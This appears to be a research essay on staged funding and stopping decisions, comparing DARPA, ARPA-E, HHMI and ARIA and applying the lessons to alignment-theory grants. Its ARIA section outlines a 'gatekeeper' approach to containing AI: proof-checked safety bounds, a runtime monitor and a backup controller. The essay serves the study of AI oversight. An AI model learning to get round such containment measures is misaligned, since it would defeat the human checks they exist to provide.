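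Harpy was also a long way from being useful. Processing a sentence cost about $5 and usually took longer than saying it. BBN's team acknowledged that none of the programme's systems was ready for immediate use. Reddy wrote that Harpy's design needed a lot of memory and would not easily extend to vocabularies above 10,000 words or to more complex grammars. He thought his group could overcome these limits, and it was already building a version that kept the network outside the computer's main memory. He expected that just evaluating Hearsay-II's potential would take "many more years of intensive research".

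DARPA had promised only five years of funding, even if the work went well, though a critic could say it changed its criteria after receiving the demonstration it had asked for. Because the programme had a fixed end, its supporters had to make a new case for more money, and nobody had to build a coalition to stop it. By contrast, averaging votes made it much harder for Open Philanthropy to stop funding MIRI.

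Speech research continued after the decision. At the NASA workshop in December 1977, the naval officer Mike Curran said that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting voice technology and that total funding from government and industry was rising. He also noticed a shift from basic research to applications, so the loss fell mainly on the kind of open-ended work that DARPA had funded. According to kube-dojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*, the programme manager Charles Wayne restarted DARPA's speech funding in the mid-1980s around shared evaluations. Shared evaluations address the earlier problem of each team choosing its own test.

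### What later speech recognition kept

The final scores were a poor guide to which ideas would last. Harpy's beam search became a standard technique, but later systems kept only part of its way of representing speech. Dragon was the first connected-speech system to use a Markov model, in which each step through the network has a probability. Lowerre left those probabilities out of Harpy. Later researchers restored them and estimated them from large amounts of recorded speech, and such models dominated the field from the 1980s until neural networks replaced them.

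Hearsay-II was less accurate and slower than Harpy, but its design spread to other fields. It consisted of independent programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as syllables or grammar. They communicated by posting guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other programs could extend or reject them. Erman and colleagues list uses of this design in image understanding and working out the structure of protein crystals.

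DARPA deserves only part of the credit for modern speech recognition. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces many of the technology's capabilities to early work by statisticians, electrical engineers and information theorists, and stresses how long it took to turn research into products. The funder of a stalled agenda can still learn from Dragon, which by 1976 looked like an obsolete step on the way to Harpy. A funder who had preserved only the winning system would have lost the more important idea. One of the specialist contractors was still writing a report on the whole programme in late 1977, after funding had ended.

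### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA's current work on quantum computers uses a broader final test. In July 2024, DARPA began the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, a three-stage programme to find out whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines "useful" as producing results worth more than the machine costs.

| Stage | What the company must do | Length | Maximum award | Active companies on 8 October 2026 |
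|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a machine that it could plausibly build | Six months | $1M | 2 |
| B | Produce a research plan, identify its risks and specify prototypes to reduce them | One year | $15M | 7 |
| C | Let a government team test whether the machine can be built and works as intended | Several years | $300M | 6 |

Companies submitted written abstracts and gave day-long presentations to a panel of American experts to enter Stage A. In April 2025 DARPA chose 18 companies and named 16 of them (DARPA, 2025). Eleven of the 16 had entered Stage B by November, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). In October 2026 four of the 11 moved on to Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot programme. The other seven were still in Stage B.

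These figures show which companies passed each gate more reliably than which failed. DARPA removes a company from its list when the company completes a stage, and puts it back only after awarding it a contract for the next one. A missing company may have failed or withdrawn, or it may be waiting for a contract. Records from ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA, show terminations more clearly.

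At the maximum awards, funding 18 companies in Stage A and 11 in Stage B would cost $183 million, less than funding a single company in Stage C. IonQ's Stage C agreement is worth up to $300 million and runs through 2029, but Edwards (2026) reports in *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* that money beyond the first instalment depends on later decisions by Congress and DARPA. Meanwhile, DARPA's team will test several generations of IonQ's machines against the company's own plan.

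This independent team is an important difference from the speech programme. Its members examine components, whole subsystems and algorithms, and use federal and state test facilities. Joe Altepeter, who managed the newer programme at the time, said in 2025 that the team would check whether companies could "go the distance — not just meet next year's milestones".

The definition of success is also harder to exploit than a target number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Atom Computing says it has built systems with more than 1,200 qubits (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). A qubit target would have had the same flaw as the 1,000-word vocabulary, because a machine can have many qubits and still make too many errors to compute anything valuable. Comparing value with cost avoids this, though DARPA still has to decide what a computation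 is worth.

The companies DARPA is evaluating use very different kinds of qubit, and it judges each one on its own merits, so all of them could pass or none. It also lets new approaches in late. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) invited companies with ideas that DARPA had not yet evaluated to apply for Stage A. By October 2026 the programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, had said that DARPA increasingly expected someone to succeed by 2033, but all six companies in Stage C still have to pass DARPA's tests.

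### Milestones for alignment theory

DARPA's method works best when people can measure the end result and compare rival approaches by it. An examiner can count the sentences a speech system misunderstands, or compare a trapped-ion computer with a silicon one by what each can calculate and at what price. Alignment theory has no similar measure to show whether MIRI's logical induction or ARC's estimation algorithms had come closer to aligning an advanced AI.

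Staging also saves less money in theoretical research than in engineering. A quantum company's maximum award rises 300-fold between the first stage and the last, so rejecting a company early avoids nearly all the cost. Three theorists cost about as much in their first year as in their fifth. If they need four years to produce anything a reviewer can judge, the funder will have spent most of the money by the first informative review.

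Small agendas rarely have competing teams, either. The speech programme had five main teams, and Carnegie Mellon tried several designs. If the only three people working on an agenda fail, a funder cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the team was. Paying a second group to work on the same problem would help, though for some agendas there may be nobody else to hire.

Defenders of milestones can fairly reply that theory has intermediate products too, and that a funder can set gates on lemmas, counterexamples or formal definitions. In Stage A, DARPA pays for a description of the machine on paper, long before a company has built it. But each kind of gate needs its own safeguards.

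A team can meet a milestone that asks for a lemma by narrowing the problem, as Harpy did with its restricted grammar. It can nearly always prove something if it makes the assumptions strong enough. If a funder had asked ARC only to beat sampling on networks 256 neurons wide, ARC could have passed with shallow, random networks and learned little about trained ones. The funder should therefore state in the milestone which assumptions the team may make and which it may not add later.

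Counterexamples are easier to judge because outsiders can check them even if they think the whole agenda is misguided. A funder could pay for a year's work on a precise conjecture and accept either a proof or a refutation. The team may still respond to a counterexample by weakening the conjecture, much as Prout's supporters halved their unit of atomic weight. Before the year starts, the funder and the team can agree on the weakest version that would justify another grant.

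Formal definitions are the hardest to examine, because a definition can be precise and still describe the wrong thing. ARC's idea of a "mechanistic" estimate, for example, is still informal. As a gate, a funder could ask for a formal definition within a year, then give it to two outside groups with ten algorithms, some of which ARC had already classified. If the groups disagreed about which algorithms qualified, the definition would be too vague. If they agreed with each other but not with ARC, it would be precise but would describe the wrong thing.

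A team could pass all these gates and still produce a theory that nobody can use to align an AI. Open Philanthropy's advisors had this worry about MIRI, and better proofs did not remove it. Heilmeier's fourth question, about who would care, needs its own test. For example, a funder could require that within six years engineers outside the team use the theory to find a fault in a model, one that standard methods had missed. The deadline would be partly arbitrary, and the team might reasonably ask for longer, but the team would at least have to name a use for the theory before the funding began. ARIA, a British research agency that adapted DARPA's model, has tried staged funding on a mathematical approach to AI safety.

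## ARPA-E and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute: strict and lenient review compared

ARPA-E and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), two American research funders, review research in nearly opposite ways. ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA, rates each project every three months and can end one early. HHMI, a private funder of biologists, supports researchers for five years at a time and tolerates a poor start. Economists have studied both, in part to learn whether close supervision or patience produces better research.

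### How ARPA-E rates its projects

An ARPA-E project costs $2.3 million on average and typically lasts two to three years. Before the work starts, the research team and an ARPA-E programme director agree on a budget, timetable and technical milestones. Programme directors serve three-year terms, and the law requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

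Every quarter the team reports its progress and the director rates the project green, yellow or red. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a major go/no-go milestone and may not recover. The agency still gives such ratings, and in slides for a new group of teams it warned that its view would not always match a team's own (ARPA-E, 2024).

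Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. The National Academies give more detailed figures from the same researchers' earlier analysis of the agency's first six years. Directors rated 55% of project quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The table below follows projects from one quarter to the next.

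| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

One in three projects that ARPA-E rated red had a better rating a quarter later. This overstates how often projects in trouble recover, because it leaves out those that ARPA-E ended before their next rating, including some of the worst.

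Directors also changed the milestones. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database did not reliably record changes to a target or a due date. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why and what the team had learned, and might then lower, postpone or drop the target. When a team met its targets too easily, the director might raise the later ones. This is a sensible way to run uncertain research, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret, since a project can return to green when the team makes progress or when the director makes the milestone easier.

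ARPA-E was strict about how often it reviewed projects, but much less strict about what it did after a review. The average project received $0.2 million and half a year more than planned.

### Which projects ended early

ARPA-E ended 25 projects early. The National Academies give the total number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the share ended early was either 6% or 11%. About 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, so most projects that ran into serious trouble still went to full term.

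ARPA-E had no fixed rule for stopping. If it had ended every project after two red quarters in a row, it would have stopped at least 25% of its projects (39% × 66%), assuming that a first red rating is as likely to persist as any other. Some projects with consecutive red quarters recovered and finished. The National Academies defend the directors' discretion with the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a few months, which would slow the work for reasons unrelated to the idea's merit.

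The clearest predictor of an early end was a red rating in the last quarter, which 22 of the 25 projects had. But the same director gives the rating and recommends ending the project, so some of those red ratings may reflect a decision the director had already made.

ARPA-E projects that changed director were no more likely to end early than those that didn't, although directors' short terms are supposed to make stopping easier. About 70% of projects changed director at least once, and the comparison allowed for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. Only 25 projects ended early, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

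### What happened to the projects that ended

Nobody knows whether ARPA-E ended the right projects, because nobody saw what the 25 would have done with the rest of their money. Goldstein and Kearney came closest to an answer by looking at projects whose schedules or budgets the agency had cut. These were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects of a similar final size that had not been cut. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would tend to do worse than one that had received $2 million as planned.

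The two researchers conclude that active management can limit the risk of a portfolio and make public research money more productive. If they are right, staff recognised the weaker projects and moved money away from them. But the cut itself may have caused some of the weakness, since a team that loses six months may lose the months in which it would have written its papers. We cannot tell these two explanations apart from the data.

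An agency could use a lottery to learn whether the projects it ends would have succeeded. After deciding to end a group of projects, it could choose a few at random and let them run to full term. This would probably take a long time, because endings are rare and late successes are probably rarer. If ARPA-E had spared five of the 25 projects it ended, and one in ten such projects would eventually have succeeded, it would have had only a 41% chance of seeing even one success.

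ARPA-E had funded more than 1,700 projects by 2025, according to the Association of American Universities (2025), so the termination figures cover only a small early part of its work. More data may come from X-Labs, a programme started by the US National Science Foundation that offers research teams up to $1.5 billion in funding structured around milestones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* welcomes the programme and acknowledges that it has critics. If the foundation tracks the teams it drops as carefully as the ones it keeps, other funders could learn how many of its decisions to stop funding were mistakes.

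### Stopping as a reason to start

One benefit of strict review is that a funder who can stop projects early can start riskier ones. ARPA-E would not have funded about half of its projects if it had simply chosen the applications with the best reviewer scores. Among applications with the same average score, its directors were more likely to pick the ones that reviewers disagreed about. A minority agenda would probably fare better under this system than under one that follows average scores.

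Suppose a three-year project costs 1 unit a year and has a 10% chance of a success worth 25 units. The expected return is 2.5 units and the cost is 3, so the funder should refuse. If a review after the first year stops 60% of the hopeless projects and none of the good ones, the expected cost falls to 1.92 units and the project becomes worth starting.

This depends heavily on the quality of the review. If the reviewers also stop more than a quarter of the good projects, the gain disappears and the funder should go back to refusing. An engineer who inspects a battery every three months may well be accurate enough to avoid this. Open Philanthropy struggled to find people qualified to judge MIRI's work, which suggests that reviewers of alignment theory may not be.

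### Five years without a test

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examines lenient review by comparing HHMI investigators in biology with similar biologists who depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

| | HHMI investigator | Typical NIH project grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the money supports | A scientist, who may change direction | A defined project |
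| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three years |
| First review | Lenient | As strict as later ones |
| After a refusal | Two years of phase-out funding | The grant ends |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Limited |

HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would not show what effect the funding had. The researchers instead compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They used each person's record to estimate how likely HHMI would have been to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment. A lasting difference in talent between the groups should mostly cancel out, because it would have affected their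 work before that date too.

HHMI's investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also moved further from their earlier topics. But they produced 35% more flops, defined as papers that attracted fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, adjusted for age.

"Incentives and Creativity" interprets the increase in flops among HHMI investigators' papers as a sign that they were taking more risks. If HHMI had only spotted people who were about to do brilliant work, there should have been more hits and fewer flops. This is a good argument, but the numbers only partly support it. Flops rose roughly in line with total output, which grew by 39%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became major hits rose by about 40%. More hits at the same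 rate of failure could come from bolder research or from better-equipped laboratories.

HHMI provides generous funding and prestige as well as patience, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. The institute's selection panels may also have known about promising results that were not yet in researchers' published records. Still, a near doubling of top papers is large, and patience plausibly explains part of it. As Pierre Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

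### Why paying for late success encourages exploration

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out when that belief should matter. In his model, a researcher works for two periods and in each can use a familiar method, try a new one or do nothing. The employer cannot see which the researcher chooses, only whether each period ends in success or failure. The new method is less likely to succeed at first than the familiar one, but a success would show that it is the better of the two.

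An example with invented numbers shows the effect. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to succeed 80% of the time or never, so its first trial has a 40% chance of success. A researcher who tries the new method once, then repeats it after a success or returns to the familiar method after a failure, can expect 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02 successes over the two trials. Using the familiar method twice gives 1.00, so the employer should slightly prefer the experiment. The researcher's preference depends on the contract. In this table, each rewarded success pays 1 unit.

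| What the contract rewards | Expected pay, familiar method twice | Expected pay, new method first | Better choice for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1.00 | 1.02 | New, barely |
| Every success, with dismissal after a failure in period 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | Familiar |
| Only success in period 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | New |
| Only success in period 2, with dismissal after a failure in period 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | New |

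Dismissal reverses the choice in the second row because experimenting was worthwhile only if the researcher could return to the familiar method after a failure. When the researcher is paid for late success, as in the third row, an early failure carries no penalty, and whatever the researcher learned from it still helps in the second period.

The last row shows that a threat of dismissal does not always make people cautious. Manso found that the threat can encourage or discourage exploration, because it deters people from doing nothing but also pushes them towards the familiar method. It is useful if the main temptation is to do nothing, but harmful if the new method takes so much more effort than the familiar one that the main temptation is to play safe.

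The best contract for exploration in Manso's model pays someone who fails and then succeeds more than someone who succeeds and then fails. When the new method is very unlikely to work, it can be cheapest to pay something for early failure, since failing is then the best available evidence that the researcher tried it. The employer also has to commit in advance. A series of short contracts works well for familiar work, but it cannot reproduce the best contract for exploration, and in some cases no series of short contracts will get anyone to explore. The researcher also needs prompt feedback to know when to give up on the new method. HHMI's long awards and detailed reviews fit this description well.

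### A threat in the laboratory

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas with 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. In the main experiment, each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a decent strategy in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The most profitable strategy was to sell a very different lemonade near the school, but anyone who moved there without changing the recipe and price would earn less than before.

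The researchers randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. Under two of the schemes, the experiment would end after ten periods for anyone whose profits by then were less than 800 francs, the laboratory's currency. Under one of these two, anyone whose experiment ended early would also receive 250 francs, worth $2.50.

| Pay scheme | Choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the best location at the end |
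|---|---|---|
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20, with threat | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with threat and severance | 59% | 65% |

The threat removed most of the benefit of paying for late success. People facing it explored about as little as those who earned a share of all their profits, and several said afterwards that it had left them no room to experiment. The more risk-averse participants did worst. With no stake in the result, many people on fixed wages did not bother to keep track of what they had tried.

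The benefit of severance is less certain than the harm from the threat. For the two schemes with a threat, the last column leaves out participants whose experiment ended early, 18% of those without severance and 27% of those with it. When Ederer and Manso included everyone's location after ten periods, the threat was still clearly harmful, but the improvement from severance was no longer statistically significant. Severance did increase exploration in the first ten periods, though the effect was barely statistically significant.

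The threat had this effect partly because the researchers set the threshold at 800 francs, which they note participants could reach without exploring at all. If the safe method in the example from Manso's model were certain to pass the first review, the last row of the table would change, and the researcher would expect 0.50 units from playing safe and only 0.32 from trying the new method. If safe work could not reach the threshold, people would not have this reason to avoid exploring.

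### What carries over to a small theory team

ARPA-E's ratings, like DARPA's milestones, suit technologies whose performance people can measure. In a paper on ARPA agencies more broadly, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues say the model best suits mission-oriented research on young technologies whose performance may be about to improve. If three theorists spent two quarters discovering that their definition was wrong, a director would have little basis for choosing a colour rating. ARPA-E's practice of asking what a team learned from a missed milestone transfers to alignment research better than its timetable does.

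The HHMI result has a different limitation, because HHMI supported proven scientists who were free to drop an idea that was not working. The study is therefore evidence for patience with researchers, but it provides little evidence about patience with a particular idea. Funders of alignment theory often make a single decision about the researchers and the idea, because the grant pays a team to pursue its agenda. A theorist whose salary depends on the agenda has a strong reason not to report that it has failed.

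A funder could copy what may be the most useful part of HHMI's system by promising three theorists five years of support whether or not they stay with their agenda. It could also ask them each year what would make them leave it. The funder might lose some money on people who never find anything better, but it would hear about dead ends sooner from the people who understand them best. The case is weaker for a team with no record in any field, since HHMI never tried this with such people.

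The lemonade experiment lasted about an hour, and a better location always existed. Nobody can promise that a better approach exists in alignment theory, so a funder can learn from the experiment how to get people to search, but not whether the search is worth paying for. Its lesson about thresholds still applies, because the theorist's equivalent of the business district is the small, publishable lemma that follows easily from earlier work. If a funder threatens to stop unless the team publishes two papers a year, the team can keep its funding by proving such lemmas and leaving the hard problem alone. A demand to prove or refute a named conjecture is harder to satisfy with safe work.

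A harder test also makes failure more likely, which strengthens the case for severance. People knew about both HHMI's two years of phase-out funding and the $2.50 in the laboratory before they decided what risks to take. If a funder announces an exit grant only when it withdraws, the grant may help a team finish its papers, but it comes too late to encourage risk-taking.

Such a promise is expensive when most agendas fail. In the worked example at the start, where a year of work costs 2 units and the funder stops after four years without a result, about 94% of agendas end without one. Promising each of them one more year would cut the average gain per agenda from 4 units to about 2. The funder would recover that loss if bolder work raised the share of agendas that succeed from 5.9% to just under 7%.

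## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: stages, contract terms and cancelled phases

Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to fund ambitious research, and ARIA chooses programmes that it thinks are unlikely to succeed without its help. One of them is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million attempt to produce AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety. In 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million machine learning phase before any team had won the money, and in 2026 it cancelled a second phase. It cancelled both because general AI progress had undermined their assumptions, not because any team had failed.

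### What the programme set out to build

The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, thought the usual safety tests give too little assurance. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) points out that evaluators can try only a finite number of prompts on a model. They can show that the model is unsafe by finding a problem, but if they find none, they learn little about the prompts they did not try. He wanted a guarantee that would cover every situation in a mathematical model of the world.

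He proposed a "gatekeeper", a process that lets an AI system act only after a proof shows that its risk is acceptably low. For an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as harm.
2. The people affected agree on a limit. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the system harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
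3. A powerful AI produces a control system for the grid, along with a proof that the control system stays within the limit.
4. A simple program checks the proof. Engineers can verify this program themselves, so they don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.
5. People decide whether to deploy the control system. If they do, a monitor watches for data that do not fit the model.

With testing alone, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials. A proof covers every condition the model allows, but nothing the model leaves out. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers missed an important way for the grid to fail, the real risk could be about 1%, however good the proof. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models.

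Proving anything about a large neural network is hard, but one technique he cites avoids much of the difficulty. Engineers add a simple backup controller. Before each action, a checker tests whether the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check guarantees that it can make the grid safe. The engineers have to prove that the grid starts in a recoverable state and that the checker is reliable, but not that the neural network always chooses well.

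Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas, each of which would challenge a claim that sceptics make.

| Area | Claim to refute | Planned demonstration | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Software that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and safety rules | Continues, with more money and a wider scope |
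| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets such a specification would not be competitive | A simulated controller with proven safety bounds that outperforms unproven ones | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI | A working system in a real organisation | Second phase cancelled in 2026; now focused on cybersecurity |

He hoped that success would persuade scientists around the world that people could still benefit from frontier AI if they used it only inside such safeguards. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers could agree to this restriction if society could make itself safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and if the safeguarded systems would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

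The theorists who worked on the tools had a lot of freedom. Dalrymple expected them to change problems every quarter or even every month, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. That criterion suits a field that has no agreed framework yet, but it is a weak test of whether the field is worth funding, because a group can build on its own results for years and still be wrong about the foundations.

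### The £18 million competition

ARIA split the machine learning area into two phases, with a stage gate between them. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's April call for proposals, offered up to five teams a total of £1 million. Each team would have one or two full-time staff and 3.5 months to write a detailed plan. ARIA would then give £18 million to a single organisation for work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Teams without first-phase funding could also apply for the £18 million.

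The first phase would cost only about a twentieth of the total, and ARIA would have several detailed plans to compare before it spent the rest. ARIA also warned applicants that it might "choose to fund zero teams" if none of them gave it enough confidence, so it could refuse everyone without breaking a promise.

Two of the five technical questions ARIA asked applicants were unusual. Applicants had to propose ways to measure progress and record how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on them. They then had to forecast how those scores would change over two years, given both their own work and general improvements in AI. ARIA could use the answers to estimate how much a team would add to what the AI industry would produce anyway.

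ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the second phase, allowed applicants up to ten pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on how they would run the organisation. ARIA thought the new methods would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it wanted a British non-profit with strong security and a board committed to the public interest. The winner also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

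### ARIA's grant letter as a stage gate

ARIA also has ways to stop after it has made an award. It uses the contract in ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) for universities and other recipients that do not sell goods or services. The latest version appears to be 1.6, dated 30 October 2024. Under it, ARIA reviews each project every quarter against a list of agreed outputs, and may then do any of five things:

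- let the project continue as planned
- raise or lower the grant
- redefine the outputs
- require remedial work
- end the agreement.

ARIA can end a grant for reasons that have little to do with results, such as misleading information from the team or the departure of a key researcher without an acceptable successor. It can also end a grant for poor performance. ARIA and the team can agree on a remedial plan, and if performance still does not improve, the team is in default. If the team could fix a problem, ARIA must explain what is wrong and give the team a reasonable chance to fix it.

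Either side may end all or part of the agreement without giving a reason, as long as it gives 60 days' notice. If ARIA does so, it pays any costs the team cannot avoid, provided its total payments stay within the original grant. The team must return unspent money and, if ARIA asks, write an exit plan for closing the work down or handing it to someone else.

These terms let ARIA stop a project, but they contain no kill criterion. Any required results are in the milestones that each team negotiates separately. ARIA writes in its guidance for applicants that it would end an agreement on performance grounds if a team neither made progress against its milestones nor found another way to contribute to the programme. Allowing for other contributions is sensible when research is uncertain, but it also gives a struggling team grounds to argue against termination.

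Like ARPA-E, ARIA rates projects red, amber or green. It reserves green for exceptional progress and expects many projects to spend much of their time at amber, which it says is not a negative judgement. Teams can therefore admit uncertainty without much fear. But an amber rating gives ARIA little help in deciding whether to continue a project, because it covers both high-risk projects that are still worth funding and projects that are slowly failing.

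Sixty days is very little time for a small theory team to find other support. Biologists who lost their Howard Hughes funding had two years. ARIA's terms make joining a project less risky for doctoral students than for postdoctoral researchers. If ARIA has agreed to fund a student for a whole PhD and then ends the project early, it keeps paying the student, who works out a revised topic with a supervisor. For other staff, it covers at most the normal legal and contractual costs of ending their employment, and only for named people whom the team hired for the project.

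The contracts also differ on publication. ARIA's *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024) requires people who work outside any organisation to publish or report publicly on the outcome within 18 months of the end of the funding period. They may delay to protect confidential information or intellectual property, or for another substantial reason if ARIA agrees. The reporting and publication terms in the standard letter contain no such duty and only require a team to notify ARIA before it publishes, normally 30 days ahead. Teams complete a short closure report for ARIA, with a section on what they learned, but a university group could lose its grant and never tell other researchers why the idea had failed. ARIA could prevent this by adding the 18-month duty to the standard letter.

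### How ARIA stopped the competition

Applications for the £18 million were to close on 1 October 2025. In the year before that, every new frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He describes what happened next in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

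Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that ARIA would more likely than not select no team. He now expected general-purpose models to have "many of these capabilities" soon, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began.

Even so, Dalrymple had planned to complete the selection. He says it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the process so late. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call. ARIA published the interview on 28 November.

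The interview is ARIA's own account, and ARIA had an interest in appearing decisive. But the account is unflattering in one respect, because the person who knew the programme best expected the competition to have no winner and would have let it run if a colleague had not suggested stopping.

ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the tools. This probably made it easier for Dalrymple to give up the phase, because the programme kept the funds. A team with only one small agenda has no other project to move its money to, so it has a much stronger reason to defend that agenda.

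It is less clear that ARIA should have stopped before assessing the applications. Under its timetable, reviewers would have finished by 27 October and applicants would have heard by 17 November. Stopping early saved a few weeks and a lot of reviewing, but ARIA gave up the evidence in the applications. Dalrymple thought finding a winner was unlikely, but it was still possible. The applicants had spent months working out what they could add to general AI progress, and some might have identified abilities that AI companies had no reason to develop. Reading a few 50-page proposals would have taken little effort relative to the £18 million that ARIA was redirecting.

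ARIA can reply that Dalrymple probably already knew the best plans, because he and Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director, had offered each first-phase team at least two meetings of about 90 minutes. His main objection also applied to every applicant, so a better proposal might not have changed his mind. These reasons make the decision defensible, but applicants outside the first phase had worked unpaid. ARIA could have offered them a small fee to finish and publish their proposals.

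### A second cancellation and a new director

In the first half of 2026 ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of the applications area, in which teams would have deployed AI with safety guarantees in physical systems such as energy grids. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the plan had rested on the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. In that case, developers could offer the benefits of powerful AI through narrow, proven systems instead of a general chatbot. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis.

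Projects from the first phase continued to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few of the best. In one project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they described. Because ARIA let such teams finish, another funder could use their groundwork.

Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme and Ammann replaced him as director. In May 2026 she published a new plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme changed because AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient by building tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. The new plan also renumbers the areas, so "Technical Area 2", which used to refer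 to the cancelled machine learning work, now refers to applications.

Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application because the need is urgent and there is a precedent. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, expert testers made sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, that contained formally verified software. The verified components, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led HACMS. Formal verification has always taken much more effort as systems grow, and Ammann is betting that AI can change that.

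By December 2026 ARIA was accepting applications continuously and reviewing them each quarter, according to its updated *Safeguarded AI* web page. It may make no awards in a given quarter. Teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each system. The whole programme ends in late 2027.

These attacks should produce clearer evidence than most of the original plan would have, because supporters and critics can agree on whether an attacker got in. But teams have to state which threats their software resists, and they could make the test too easy by leaving out the most likely kind of attack, much as Harpy's designers used their grammar to narrow the problem. The attacking partner should therefore approve the list of threats before work begins.

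### A stop without a missed milestone

ARIA stopped the machine learning work because much of its benefit now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's money. The work may have been as likely to succeed as ever, whereas funders usually stop an agenda because a lack of results has made success look less likely.

In the worked example at the start, success was worth 200 units, and funding was worthwhile if the agenda had at least a 5% chance of being viable. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI industry will deliver the same result in time. Success is then worth 60 units on average, and the agenda needs at least a 16.7% chance of being viable to justify funding. An agenda with a 10% chance, which was worth funding for four years before, is no longer worth funding for even one year.

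Milestones cannot reveal this change, because a machine learning team could have met every target until the end of 2027 and still produced something anyone could get from a general-purpose model.

ARIA's 2024 criteria would probably not have revealed the problem either. The first page of Dalrymple's original plan states that an ARIA programme must pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". That is the right condition, but it has no measurement or review date. The plan also lists three open questions: how to get each part started, how teams should work together and whether strong applicants would come to Britain. None concerns AI progress overtaking the work.

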